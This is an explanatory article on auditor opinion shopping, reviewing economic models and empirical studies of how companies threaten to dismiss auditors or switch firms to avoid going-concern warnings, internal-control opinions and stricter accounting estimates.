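About 2,750 US-reporting companies must get an internal-control opinion from their auditor. The SEC's May proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), counts 2,115 "large accelerated filers" and 632 "accelerated filers" that need one, based on 2024 filings. Together they are 46% of the 5,971 companies it classified.

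Whether a company needs an internal-control opinion depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. A company generally needs one if its float is at least $700 million, or if its float is at least $75 million and its yearly revenue is at least $100 million. Companies that recently went public can be exempt for up to five years.

The proposal would abolish the middle category and require the opinion only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion in two consecutive years and at least five years of public reporting. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would no longer need the opinion, leaving about 1,150 that would. The 81% figure that Georgiev cites also includes companies that are already exempt. Comments were due by 20 July 2026. The rule was still a proposal at the end of October, so the old thresholds remain in force.

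The SEC's argument is based on cost. In 2019 it estimated that the opinion costs about $210,000 a year per company, a greater burden for a small company than a large one. It also notes that the companies still covered would make up about 93.5% of total public float.

But the companies that would drop out are more likely to report ineffective controls. From 2021 to 2024, managers did so at about 16% of accelerated filers and 5% of large accelerated filers. Managers would still have to publish their own assessment, and auditors would still have to tell the audit committee in writing about any material weakness they came across, but investors would no longer get the auditor's view. At present the two views almost never differ in public. The SEC found only two disagreements in several years of data, so any argument over how serious a flaw is must take place before either side publishes.

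The newly exempt companies would lose much of their reason to shop for this opinion, because a company that expected an adverse opinion could stop paying for one. Exempt companies could still buy the opinion voluntarily, but from 2005 to 2011 no more than about 7% of them did.

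## Going-concern opinions and the threat of dismissal

A company may be able to get a cleaner opinion without changing its audit firm, partner or office. The finance chief can let the audit partner know that the company will dismiss the firm if it issues a going-concern opinion. If the partner gives way, the company publishes a clean opinion and has no auditor change to report on Form 8-K.

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when an auditor would profit from giving in to a client's threat of dismissal. In most of their models, the threat works only under fairly narrow conditions. The evidence doesn't contradict these models, but threats that work are also the hardest to detect.

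### What the auditor stands to lose

Discussions of the dismissal threat usually start with *Auditor independence, ‘low balling,’ and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981). Changing auditors is expensive because the new firm has to learn the business and the company's staff have to help it. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its own costs without losing the client. It would lose those future profits if the client left, so managers can put pressure on it by threatening dismissal.

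Audit firms know these profits are coming, so they compete for them by bidding below cost for the first year's audit, a practice called low-balling. The discount does not itself make the auditor more lenient later, because the loss on the first audit stays the same whatever opinion the auditor gives. Only future profits can influence the auditor, and it would earn those even if the law banned the discount.

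The auditor also has to consider what it would lose if it gave a clean opinion and the company then failed. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for six more years. At 5% interest, that income is worth about $1 million today. If the company fails within a year of a clean opinion, the auditor expects to lose $5 million in lawsuits, $1 million in penalties and $2 million in profits from other clients, or $8 million in all. The managers have threatened to dismiss the auditor if it issues a going-concern opinion, and the auditor believes them.

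Let p be the chance that the company fails. A failed company pays no more audit fees, so the $1 million counts only if the company survives:

Value of a clean opinion = (1 − p) × $1 million − p × $8 million

Value of a going-concern opinion = 0

The two are equal when p is 1/9, or about 11%. If the chance of failure is 5%, the auditor gains $550,000 on average by giving way. At 20%, it loses $800,000 on average. So an auditor that cared only about money would give way only if the chance of failure were below about 11%.

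The PCAOB standard doesn't specify the probability at which doubt about a company's survival becomes substantial, so an auditor could give in to a client with an 8% chance of failing and persuade itself that it had followed the rules.

But few threats of dismissal are certain to be carried out. The auditor gives way when the probability of failure, p, is below dR / (dR + L), where R is the future profits, L is the loss if the company fails after a clean opinion, and d is how much a warning adds to the chance of dismissal. In the US counts published by Choi and colleagues, companies changed auditors after 17% of going-concern opinions and 7% of clean ones, a gap of ten percentage points. Even if the whole gap came from companies dismissing auditors for the warning, d would be only 0.1, and the auditor in the example would give way only if the probability of failure was below 1.2%.

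| Loss if the company fails after a clean opinion | Auditor stops yielding at: dismissal certain | Auditor stops yielding at: warning adds ten points to the chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 11% | 1.2% |
| $4 million | 20% | 2.4% |
| $1 million | 50% | 9% |

The bottom row roughly describes an auditor in a country where investors seldom sue. There, even a fairly weak threat of dismissal could keep auditors from issuing many warnings.

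Profits also protect investors, because an auditor with many profitable clients has more to lose from a scandal. If the firm in the example has 200 other clients worth $1 million each, it loses the $2 million when two of the 200 leave, while a firm with five such clients would have to lose two of the five. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, therefore treats the spread of fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good audits.

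The calculation treats the audit firm as one person, but a partner whose career depends on a single large client may lose a great deal if it leaves, while the whole firm shares the cost of a lawsuit. This gives local offices a reason to be lenient toward the clients that matter most to them. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested for such leniency and found instead that, among potentially distressed companies, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive going-concern opinions. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, which leaves managers less room to adjust profits. The study attributes this to auditors' concern for their reputation, which suffers more when a large client fails. In terms of the example, a larger client raises both R and L, and L seems to have risen more.

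### When managers can carry out the threat

Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, showed that the profits an auditor expects from a client endanger the auditor's independence only in limited circumstances. If every competent auditor would issue the same going-concern warning, a company that switched auditors would pay the costs of switching and still get the warning, so its current auditor can ignore a threat of dismissal. Managers have leverage only when auditors disagree, which happens mostly with borderline companies.

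Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, links auditor replacement to what managers know and investors don't. If the company and its auditor have the same information, and the accounts can convey it to investors, then in general the company never replaces its auditor. But if managers know more than the auditor and the reports reflect only what the auditor knows, replacement becomes more likely as the managers' information improves and the auditor's worsens.

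A dismissal can be a sign of good news. A chief executive might know that a large customer is about to sign a contract but have nothing on paper to show the auditor, who prepares a going-concern warning based on the available evidence. The chief executive then has an honest reason to look for another auditor, and investors who understood this would not automatically treat the switch as an admission of trouble. But they can't tell this chief executive from one who only pretends to have good news.

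Dye also has a less comforting explanation of low-balling, in which auditors charge less for the first audit because of how later profits affect their reporting, not because a first audit costs more than a repeat one. Investors can't fully observe those profits. If they could, they would know how much the auditor had to lose by displeasing its client, and could give its opinion correspondingly less weight.

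Teoh (1992) considered how the share price affects the decision to dismiss an auditor. Managers compare the opinion they expect if they keep their auditor with the one they expect if they switch. Investors know this, so a change of auditor itself gives them information. If they would lower the share price in response, managers may prefer to accept an unfavourable opinion, and the auditor has less to fear from issuing one.

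The threat of dismissal is also weaker for companies that would find it difficult to switch auditors. In *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, Hennes, Leone and Miller (2013) found that severe restatements, in which companies had to correct their accounts, led to more dismissals, but mainly of auditors outside the Big 4. Among companies with a Big 4 auditor, the larger and more complex ones were less likely to dismiss it. A small manufacturer can choose among dozens of audit firms, while a multinational bank has perhaps three alternatives, some of which may be ruled out by consulting work they already sell it. The study covered dismissals after restatements rather than going-concern opinions, but companies face the same difficulties in switching after either.

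### How honest second opinions can still remove warnings

*Does Opinion Shopping Impair Auditor Independence and Audit Quality?* (Lu, 2006) presents a model in which neither threats of dismissal nor opinion shopping compromises the independence of the outgoing or incoming auditor. The incoming auditor's work is also better than the outgoing auditor's. However, switching reduces possible understatements in the accounts and increases possible overstatements.

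These results are compatible, because a company that can reject an unfavourable opinion and seek another gets a second chance to benefit from an auditor's mistake. Suppose 100 struggling companies will survive the year and 100 will fail, and every auditor honestly misjudges one company in ten. The first auditors are about to warn about 10 of the survivors and 90 of the failures. All 100 find out and switch to new auditors, who judge them afresh and warn about 1 of the 10 survivors and 81 of the 90 failures.

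| | Warnings to companies that survive | Clean opinions for companies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| If every company stays | 10 | 10 |
| If every company facing a warning switches | 1 | 19 |

In this simplified illustration, which is not Lu's own model, investors lost 9 warnings they needed and 9 false alarms, although no auditor lied or gave in to anyone. Even if the new auditors were twice as accurate as the old ones, the number of failed companies that had received clean opinions would rise from 10 to between 14 and 15.

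In Lu's model, the reactions of investors and the incoming auditor reduce what a company gains by switching. An incoming auditor can guess why a struggling company is looking for a new auditor, and take more care. That fits the finding by Choi and colleagues that warnings are more common early in an auditor's tenure. Their results on the quality of the accounts after a switch, which they contrast with Lu's, fit less well.

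Rules that target only auditor independence are too narrow. Even if every auditor were perfectly independent, a company could still choose one whose honest errors were in its favor.

### When the rival auditor knows less

A more recent model, in Deng, Li and Zhou's *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, explains favourable opinions after a switch without any opinion shopping. In the model, a company puts its audit out to tender. Its current auditor knows from experience whether the company is cheap or expensive to audit, including the risk of having to pay later for something it missed. The rival bidder knows only how common each kind of company is.

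Suppose that 20 of 100 companies cost $2 million to audit and the other 80 cost $1 million, so the average is $1.2 million. The current auditor of an expensive company bids $2 million. A rival that always bid $1.5 million would lose money, even though its bid is above the average cost. It would win all of the expensive companies and lose $500,000 on each, while the current auditors of the cheap ones would match its bid and keep them, because the model breaks ties in favour of the current auditor. Economists call this the winner's curse, since the bidder tends to win when winning is a mistake.

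The rival protects itself by bidding unpredictably between $1.2 million and $2 million, and the current auditor of a company that is cheap to audit does the same. Deng and colleagues' formulas imply that the rival wins 80% of the expensive companies and 40% of the cheap ones, so 16 expensive companies and 32 cheap ones change auditors. A third of the companies that switch are expensive to audit, compared with about 8% (4 of 52) of those that stay.

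Those expensive companies are also the ones where an auditor is most likely to issue a favourable report by mistake. According to *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, companies that switch auditors are therefore more likely to receive favourable reports than companies that stay, and they pay lower fees on average. The lower fees help distinguish this explanation from shopping for a less independent auditor, which should raise fees.

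*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), an earlier paper that uses the same kind of auction as this model, points out that the current auditor's profit in such an auction comes from knowing more than its rivals. The company doesn't know how risky its own audit is and just accepts the lowest bid, so it can't get a better opinion by threatening to take that profit away. In DeAngelo's theory it can, because everyone knows what a switch would cost.

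That argument is hard to apply to going-concern opinions because managers of a company that is running out of cash usually know more about its troubles than any auditor does, as Dye assumed. The model also rules out opinion shopping by assuming that companies always hire the lowest bidder. It shows that opinions can improve after a switch when nobody shopped, but not how often that explains the improvement.

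### Do companies punish the warning?

The threat of dismissal is credible only if companies sometimes carry it out. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (1998) compared financially distressed US companies with and without going-concern opinions, and found more auditor changes among those with them. This is better evidence than the raw gap between 17% and 7%, because both groups were in financial trouble. But the companies that received the opinions were presumably in worse trouble, which may explain part of the difference.

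Since the companies that left their auditors didn't get better opinions the next year, dismissal on average hurt the auditor without visibly helping the company. But it can still help a company indirectly, because the next partner will know about the dismissal and may be more reluctant to issue a going-concern opinion.

Carcello and Neal (2003) studied US companies that had received a new going-concern opinion, comparing those that dismissed their auditor with those that kept it. Dismissal was less likely when the audit committee was more independent of management, when its members had more corporate governance experience, and when they owned less of the company's stock. The link with independence grew stronger over time.

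The result on shareholdings is the most interesting of these. One might expect directors who own shares to watch the accounts more closely. But a going-concern opinion tends to hurt the share price, so a director with a large holding shares the managers' resentment. (Companies that choose independent directors may also be less inclined to bully an auditor in the first place, which would produce the same result even if the committee did nothing.)

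Belgium protects auditors differently, by appointing them for renewable three-year terms and requiring a company to have a good reason to remove one early. Vanstraelen (2003) found that Belgian companies were more likely to change auditors at the end of the term if they had received a going-concern opinion. So a fixed term delays the punishment but doesn't prevent it. An auditor that issues a warning in the first year still has two more years of fees coming, and the client's anger has time to fade. In the third year, the auditor is in much the same position as an American one, but has less to fear from lawsuits because litigation is much rarer in Belgium.

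If the threat of dismissal discourages going-concern opinions, an auditor that already knows it is leaving should issue more of them. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013), in *A Case Against Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?*, examined the last year before US companies changed auditors, from 2001 to 2009. They matched each company with one that had the same estimated chance of changing auditors but didn't. Outgoing auditors were about 3.7 percentage points more likely to issue a going-concern opinion in their final year, and they raised their fees by about 7% from the year before.

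Going-concern warnings may be more common in an auditor's final year simply because they lead to dismissal, since companies change auditors more often after a warning. The pattern could also mean that auditors warn more freely once they know they are losing the client. In at least 15% of the cases, the dismissal was dated no later than the annual report, so the auditor knew by then that it was leaving. A result for those cases alone would be much more convincing evidence that auditors warn more freely when they know they are leaving.

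The final-year audits also did not seem to be better, since the accounts were about 5 percentage points more likely to need a restatement later. Aier and colleagues suspect that departing auditors move their best staff elsewhere and add a warning to protect themselves against lawsuits. If so, auditors freed from the threat of dismissal may issue more warnings, but not more careful ones.

### Disputes come early in the relationship

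DeAngelo's reasoning suggests that a threat of dismissal should be strongest early in the engagement, when the auditor has the most future profit to lose. An auditor that has just won a client at a discount should be especially keen to please. Nwaeze (2024) argues the reverse in *Auditors’ Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence*. In this account, new auditors insist on strict standards because they are under scrutiny and want to prove themselves. Later they relax, and after many years with the same company they get bored and rely on last year's checklist.

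To test this, Nwaeze used auditor changes that followed disputes disclosed under Regulation S-K, reasoning that an auditor who left after a dispute, or was dismissed over one, had refused to give way.

| Event | Timing in the auditor's tenure |
|---|---|
| Resignations after a dispute | 65% in the first six years |
| Dismissals after a dispute | 60% in the first six years |
| Dismissals related to a going-concern opinion | 75% in the first six years |
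| First going-concern opinions | 64% in the first three years, 75% in the first five, 8% after year eleven |

Fewer than 10% of the dispute-related changes came after fifteen years with the same auditor. These percentages don't show on their own how the risk of a dispute changes over time, because many audit relationships end within a few years, leaving fewer in which a late dispute could occur. Nwaeze therefore uses a Cox model, which estimates the risk of a dispute-related departure in each year among the auditors still in place. That risk was also highest in the early years, after adjusting for other factors linked to auditor changes.

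The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that new auditors generally win clients by offering lenient opinions, which should lead to few early disputes. It is much weaker evidence that individual auditors become more lenient over time. A strict auditor and an aggressive finance chief will probably part in year two, while an auditor and a company that agree may stay together for twenty years. Long relationships would then have few disputes even if no auditor had changed its standards. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show that this sorting biases the usual comparisons between long and short relationships. Testing whether auditors become more lenient would require evidence on how the same pairs change over time.

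The lack of a visible dispute between an auditor and its client is also ambiguous. Nwaeze counts auditors that refused to give way and were dismissed for it. The count leaves out both an auditor that gave way in its second year and one that had nothing to object to.

A Form 8-K that discloses a dispute in the auditor's second year is therefore fairly ordinary among such disclosures, but a dispute after eighteen years is rare and probably means something unusual has happened.

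### Can a warning cause the failure it warns about?

Managers can argue that a going-concern opinion would cause an otherwise viable company to fail, because the bank would refuse to renew its loan and suppliers would demand cash. This argument may work better on an auditor than a threat of dismissal. Many loan agreements add to the risk by treating a going-concern opinion as a breach, which lets the lender demand immediate repayment.

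This also gives the auditor a small financial reason to stay silent. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example faces no threat of dismissal, and a warning would raise the chance of failure by five percentage points. The warning would cost the auditor 5% of $1 million in future profits, or $50,000. Avoiding that cost would justify risking an $8 million loss only if the chance of failure without a warning were below about 0.6%. The argument is more persuasive morally than financially, because it lets a partner who wants to keep the client believe that silence is also the kind thing to do.

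It is difficult to establish whether a going-concern opinion itself makes a company more likely to fail. Companies that receive these opinions fail more often than others, but auditors issue them because they expect trouble. Auditors also see information that outsiders can't, such as private letters from the company's bank. Companies with a warning may therefore fail more often than companies with the same published figures and no warning, even if nobody reads the warning.

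Vanstraelen's Belgian study supports the managers, finding that a going-concern opinion increased the probability of bankruptcy after allowing for the company's financial condition. The effect is plausible in Belgium, where many companies depend on banks, but the auditor's private knowledge could also explain the result. Louwers, Messina and Richard (1999) followed US companies in the years after a first going-concern opinion and found no support for a self-fulfilling effect. Citron and Taffler (2001) reached a similar conclusion for Britain. Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used statistical methods to try to separate prediction from cause in US data, and found that the warnings cause some bankruptcies but that the effect is small.

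Going-concern warnings probably do cause some failures, though far fewer than managers predict when they argue with their auditor. The harm also depends on which companies fail. A warning can destroy a company that is basically sound but short of cash and would have recovered. If the company is hopeless, the warning only makes it fail sooner, and may stop a supplier, who is not in the meeting where the finance chief argues against the warning, from delivering another month's goods on credit.

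### A threat that works leaves no switch to observe

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that threaten to dismiss their auditors over a planned going-concern opinion, 80 auditors give way, issue clean opinions and keep their clients. The other 20 issue the warning, and 10 of them are dismissed. A researcher who studies auditor switches after warnings would find only auditors who resisted and managers who retaliated. The study would miss the 80 cases in which the threat worked, because in the public record they look like ordinary audits of ordinary companies.

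Successful threats of dismissal are also a problem for Lennox's method. Some companies that kept their auditor received clean opinions only because the auditor gave in, so the method underestimates the risk of a going-concern opinion for companies that stay. Switching then appears to offer little benefit. If every threat succeeded, no company would have a reason to switch, and the test would show no sign of opinion shopping.

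Researchers therefore look for places where the pressure should be stronger or weaker and check whether opinions differ there. The study of large clients in local offices is one such test. Carcello and Neal did another in 2000, when they found that auditors of distressed US companies were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion if more of the audit committee's members had ties to management. No company has to switch for that pattern to appear. Together with their later result on dismissals, it is some of the best evidence that the threat works at least some of the time: where committees gave auditors less protection, auditors lost clients more often after warnings and also issued fewer of them. (Companies with weak committees may differ in other ways, but it isn't obvious why a company with worse governance should deserve fewer warnings.)

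Hallman, Kartapanis and Schmidt (2022), in *How do auditors respond to competition?*, estimate when a company was considering other auditors. Audit firms preparing a bid read the company's filings on the SEC's website, which leaves a trace. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to recognise this pattern and checked it against a private sample in which they knew about every bid. The method reveals contests that the current auditor won, which no Form 8-K would mention.

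*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* reports that an earlier version of the research found that competitive bidding improved the current auditor's work, as measured by later restatements. So the prospect of losing a client doesn't always make an auditor more lenient. But firms in a tender compete mostly on price and service, and the audit committee often runs the process. A finance chief who informally mentions that the board is unhappy about the going-concern paragraph applies a different kind of pressure, which can work even if no rival firm has looked at the company's filings.

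## Disputes over accounting and the search for a more permissive auditor

Finance chiefs and audit partners disagree mostly about numbers in the accounts, and they usually settle the matter before the auditor signs the report. The company gets a clean opinion whether it gives way or finds another auditor who accepts its number, so comparing opinions can't detect the kind of shopping the SEC had in mind in 1988.

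### A dispute over bad debts

Suppose a distributor's customers owe it $40 million at year-end. Some won't pay, so the company has to set up an allowance for bad debts, and any addition to the allowance reduces profit. In the past, about 3% of what customers owed went unpaid, and the finance chief wants to use 3% again. The audit partner points out that two large customers have started paying late and insists on 6%. The company then moves to an auditor who accepts 3%.

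| $ million, before tax | Outgoing auditor (6%) | Incoming auditor (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance needed at year-end | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Allowance already in the accounts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Charge against this year's profit | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Profit before the charge | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Reported profit** | **0.6** | **1.8** |
| Opinion | Clean | Clean |
| Effect on next year's profit if $2.4 million goes unpaid | 0 | −1.2 |
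| Effect on next year's profit if $1.2 million goes unpaid | +1.2 | 0 |

Changing auditors triples the company's reported profit for the year. If the company's bank requires a profit of at least $1 million, the switch also keeps the company from breaching its loan agreement.

The extra profit is only a matter of timing. If the late payers default, the company takes the missing $1.2 million charge a year later. If they pay, the outgoing auditor was too strict, and the company would have reversed the $1.2 million charge the next year. When the auditor signs, nobody knows whether the late payers will pay, so both partners can defend their percentages.

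The incoming auditor could accept 3% without being especially lenient. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) found that auditors of complex estimates overwhelmingly check management's model and seldom build their own. A partner who is new to the company and hasn't heard about the two late payers may test the 3% against past losses and find that it fits.

### What companies and auditors disagree about

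In 2005 PwC resigned as auditor of SonicWall, a network-security company, over how much the company should set aside for customer returns. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors*, a 2018 working paper by DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, gives this as an example of a dispute over an estimate. The case resembles the one about bad debts, except that the auditor ended the engagement.

The same paper summarises earlier research on which companies disclose a disagreement before changing auditors. Dhaliwal, Schatzberg and Trombley (1993) found that these companies tend to have poor profits, falling share prices, more debt and fewer current assets (cash and assets that should soon become cash). DeFond and Jiambalvo (1993) found that disagreements over accounting methods that raise profit were more common at companies whose loan agreements or executive pay gave managers a stronger reason to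 report higher profit.

Disclosed disputes typically occur at companies that are doing badly and need to report better results. That makes their managers easy to suspect, but these companies also have more estimates that are hard to get right, because their customers are slower to pay and their stock is harder to sell.

Haislip, Myers and colleagues (2017) studied disputes without relying on what companies disclose about them. Many companies announce their profit before the audit is finished, and some have to revise the figure afterwards. By comparing the two published figures, outsiders can see evidence of a dispute that is usually hidden and that the auditor probably won. Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor after such a revision, especially if it made them miss an important profit target.

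Disclosed disagreements are probably not typical of all disputes. Smith and Nichols (1982), whom Lennox cites, found that share prices fell when a company disclosed a disagreement along with a change of auditor, so managers have a reason to avoid such disclosures. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* compared changes of auditor at different times of year. Companies that switched during fieldwork made the fewest damaging disclosures, and those that switched in the first three quarters made the most. This is surprising because a serious dispute would be the most likely reason for switching during fieldwork.

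### Strict auditors and the clients who leave them

Auditor conservatism is an auditor's tendency to require lower reported profits, or to issue modified opinions more readily, than other auditors would. It arises because investors sue auditors almost exclusively over profits that turn out to have been too high, so an auditor who is unsure whether the right allowance is 3% or 6% is safer with 6%. Managers therefore have a reason to prefer an auditor who is less worried about being sued.

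Krishnan (1994) found that auditors had applied a stricter threshold for modified opinions to companies that later switched auditors. At the same level of debt and losses, these companies were more likely to have received a modified opinion than companies that stayed. This suggests that companies leave because of how strict the auditor is, and not only because of the opinion it gave.

But a threshold estimated from published figures leaves out whatever the auditor knew privately, which can make a well-informed auditor look strict. Krishnan's other main result, that companies leaving after a modified opinion didn't get better opinions the next year, adds to this doubt. If their old auditors had merely been unusually strict, an ordinary new auditor should have been more lenient on average. If the companies were worse than they looked, they would have taken their problems with them to the new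 auditor. (First-year caution could also explain why opinions didn't improve.)

DeFond and Subramanyam (1998), in *Auditor changes and discretionary accruals*, studied profits rather than audit opinions. Discretionary accruals lowered profit in the outgoing auditor's last year and were generally not significantly different from zero in the incoming auditor's first year. The reductions were concentrated among companies more likely to be sued, where a worried auditor would push hardest for lower profits.

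The companies may have left because their auditors were too conservative and they wanted what DeFond and Subramanyam call "a more reasonable successor", or because the auditors were rightly limiting the companies' reported profits.

The first-year figures somewhat support the more innocent explanation. If companies had switched auditors to escape justified limits on their accounting, they should have reported unusually high profits after the switch, and on average they didn't. But, as with audit opinions, the average could hide a minority of companies that did.

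Researchers could get better evidence by checking what happened to the disputed items. In the distributor's case, they could wait a year and count the unpaid bills. If companies that left their auditors had generally set aside 6% and lost 3%, the auditors were too strict, but if the losses were 6%, the auditors were right. Later restatements would also help. So would the incoming auditor's record with its other clients, because a company looking for a reasonable auditor doesn't need an unusually permissive one.

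### How errors in measuring accruals weaken the evidence

DeFond and Subramanyam acknowledge a third possible explanation, financial distress, which doesn't involve the auditor's attitude. They can't rule it out because of how researchers estimate discretionary accruals.

Most use some version of a model published by Jones in 1991. In the version that Becker, DeFond and colleagues (1998), in *The Effect of Audit Quality on Earnings Management*, used, the researcher estimates normal accruals by comparing companies with each other instead of following one company over time. In its usual form, the model is:

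Accruals / A = α(1 / A) + β₁(change in sales / A) + β₂(property and equipment / A) + ε

A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year. Growing sales usually mean more unpaid invoices, which raise accruals, and more equipment means more depreciation, which lowers them. Researchers estimate α, β₁ and β₂ from similar companies and treat the unexplained part of accruals, ε, as discretionary.

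For example, the model might predict accruals of −$4 million for a company with assets of $100 million. If a customer goes bankrupt and the company has to write off $3 million of goods made specially for that customer, its accruals come to −$7 million. The model has no term for a customer's bankruptcy, so it classifies the extra −$3 million, or 3% of assets, as discretionary, although any auditor would have required the write-off. The next year there is nothing to write off, and discretionary accruals return to zero.

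If the company changes auditors between those two years, it shows the same pattern that DeFond and Subramanyam found. Distressed companies both write off more and change auditors more often, so enough cases like this could produce the whole result. They are also more likely to be sued, so the result's concentration among companies with high litigation risk doesn't rule out this explanation.

Errors unrelated to distress do less damage. They make individual figures unreliable, but in a large sample they mostly cancel out, and they are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

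One way to deal with the problem is to compare companies in nearly the same condition. Lohwasser and Zhou (2024), in *Earnings Management, Auditor Changes and Ethics*, examined companies whose earnings per share fell short of analysts' forecasts by no more than a cent. These companies were more likely to change auditors within the next year, even when compared only with companies that had just met their forecasts. A shortfall that small is hardly a sign of distress, and a slightly smaller allowance for bad debts could have prevented it, so a manager might well blame the auditor.

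Lohwasser and Zhou also found lower earnings quality after the change, but that result still relies on the size of discretionary accruals, regardless of direction. By this measure, a company's accounts would count as worse whether it became too cautious or exaggerated its profit.

### Changes in accounting estimates after a switch

DeFond, Zhang and Zhao avoided the accruals model altogether by studying changes that companies have to disclose. If a company decides that its machines will last twelve years instead of eight, it must report the effect on profit in a note to its accounts and explain the change. Researchers can therefore read the exact amount and don't have to estimate it. (For routine estimates such as bad debts, a company has to disclose the effect only if it is material, so the distributor's allowance might not appear.)

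In *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* they covered 1,528 US companies and 1,809 changes of auditor from 2004 to 2015, and compared the last three years with the outgoing auditor to the first three with the incoming one. They read the notes on all 586 changes of estimate and separated those that managers made at their own discretion from those that involved an outside party, such as a court, a tax authority or an independent valuer. Their counts give the following:

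| Change of estimate | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| At managers' discretion, raising profit | 82 | 180 |
| At managers' discretion, lowering profit | 88 | 76 |
| Involving an outside party, raising profit | 40 | 46 |
| Involving an outside party, lowering profit | 29 | 45 |

Only the discretionary changes that raised profit became much more common, more than doubling in frequency. After adjusting for company characteristics, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao estimate an increase of 2.5 percentage points, from 2% of company-years. The average size of these changes also rose by 1.5% of total assets, from 1.1%.

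This pattern is hard to explain without some form of permissiveness. A new auditor that took a fresh look at old assumptions should have found some too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but discretionary changes that lowered profit became slightly rarer. Among discretionary changes that raised profit, those to the useful lives of buildings, machines and other long-term assets rose from 25 to 50, and those involving revenue rose from 1 to 25.

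After switching auditors, companies made 180 discretionary profit-raising accounting changes. At the earlier rate, they would have made about 90. Even if opinion shopping explains all the extra changes, they amount to only about one for every 20 auditor switches.

Companies that made these changes after a switch were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to have to correct their profits downwards later. The average likelihood for the whole sample was 4.8%. A restatement doesn't have to concern the estimate itself. Swisher Hygiene, one of the companies in the study, cut its depreciation by $1.6 million in 2011 by extending the lives of its assets. In 2016 the SEC charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas in 2011, including its allowance for bad debts. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao think such changes of estimate are generally a visible sign that managers are also overstating profit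 elsewhere.

Opinion shopping may also delay restatements. Singer and Zhang (2022), in *Do companies try to conceal financial misstatements through auditor shopping?*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts and concluded that the errors would have been discovered sooner if the companies had made the opposite decision about whether to keep their auditor.

The evidence on share prices is weaker than it first appears. In years when companies made a discretionary change of estimate that raised profit, their market-adjusted returns were 26 percentage points lower after switching auditors than before. But the results imply that these companies did about 14 points better than others before the switch and about 12 points worse after it, so more than half of the gap comes from unusually good returns under the old auditor. The returns are also from the same year as the change of estimate,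 so they may reflect bad news about the business that led managers to look for extra profit.

Among financially distressed companies, those that made such an accounting change after switching auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to get a going-concern opinion, compared with an average rate of 29%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a change that brings in no cash. Assuming that machines will last longer doesn't help a company repay a loan, though higher reported profit may keep it from breaching the loan's terms. The new auditor may also have been lenient about both the accounting change and the going-concern opinion. Going-concern opinions at these companies had already started to decline in the year before the switch. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao suggest that managers were having some success in pressing the outgoing auditor. That is possible, but it makes the decline harder to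 attribute to the new auditor.

### Did the companies look for a permissive auditor?

An increase in profit-raising changes of estimate after a switch doesn't prove that companies switched in order to make them, but DeFond, Zhang and Zhao have some evidence on their motives. The changes were more common after companies switched in the fourth quarter, and after they disclosed a dispute with the outgoing auditor. A disclosed consultation with the incoming auditor made no difference, perhaps because companies that consult an auditor about a doubtful treatment take care to avoid having to disclose it.

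The study's best evidence comes from the auditors' other clients. For each audit office, the study compares how often clients other than the switching company reported profit-raising changes in accounting estimates with the rate predicted from those clients' characteristics. The outgoing offices were 1.5 percentage points below the predicted rate, and the incoming offices were 0.5 points above it. The switching company's own troubles can't directly explain this, since its accounts are excluded.

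Companies could have moved to these offices for other reasons, such as lower fees, and the comparison doesn't show that the incoming auditors were knowingly permissive. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao say they can't tell an auditor who goes along with managers from one who doesn't yet know the company well enough to object. Profit is overstated for investors either way, but the difference matters to regulators. A penalty may deter the first kind of auditor, but it won't teach the second kind about the client's business.

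*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report Positive News?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), the published version, focuses on dismissals. It again links profit-raising changes after a dismissal to more restatements and fewer going-concern opinions. The companies were also more likely to hit their earnings targets, less likely to breach their loan terms and more likely to get SEC letters about their estimates. Profit-lowering changes had none of these associations. The abstract no longer mentions share returns.

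The published version also found that high-quality incoming auditors and strong corporate governance made this kind of shopping harder. That fits the idea that companies need a permissive, or at least inattentive, auditor to succeed at it.

### Avoiding a write-down of goodwill

Goodwill gives managers and auditors even more to disagree about. If a company pays $100 million for a business whose separate assets are worth $60 million after subtracting its debts, it records the other $40 million as goodwill. US companies have to test goodwill every year and write it down if the business is no longer worth what the accounts say.

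Whether a company must write down a business it owns depends on forecasts. Suppose the business is on the books at $100 million and should produce $8 million in cash next year, growing at 2% a year indefinitely, and investors require a return of 10%. The business is worth $8 million / (0.10 − 0.02) = $100 million, so no write-down is needed. If the auditor will accept growth of only 1%, the business is worth $8 million / 0.09, or about $89 million, and the company has to write off about $11 million, even though the auditor cannot prove that the lower growth rate is the right one.

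Managers dislike writing down goodwill because it suggests that the company paid too much for an acquisition. Ayres, Neal and colleagues (2019) found in *Auditing Goodwill in the Post-Amortization Era* that US companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor after a goodwill write-down, and that dismissal was more likely when the write-down decision was less favourable to the company. The auditors they hired next were, on average, more favourable to clients in decisions about goodwill.

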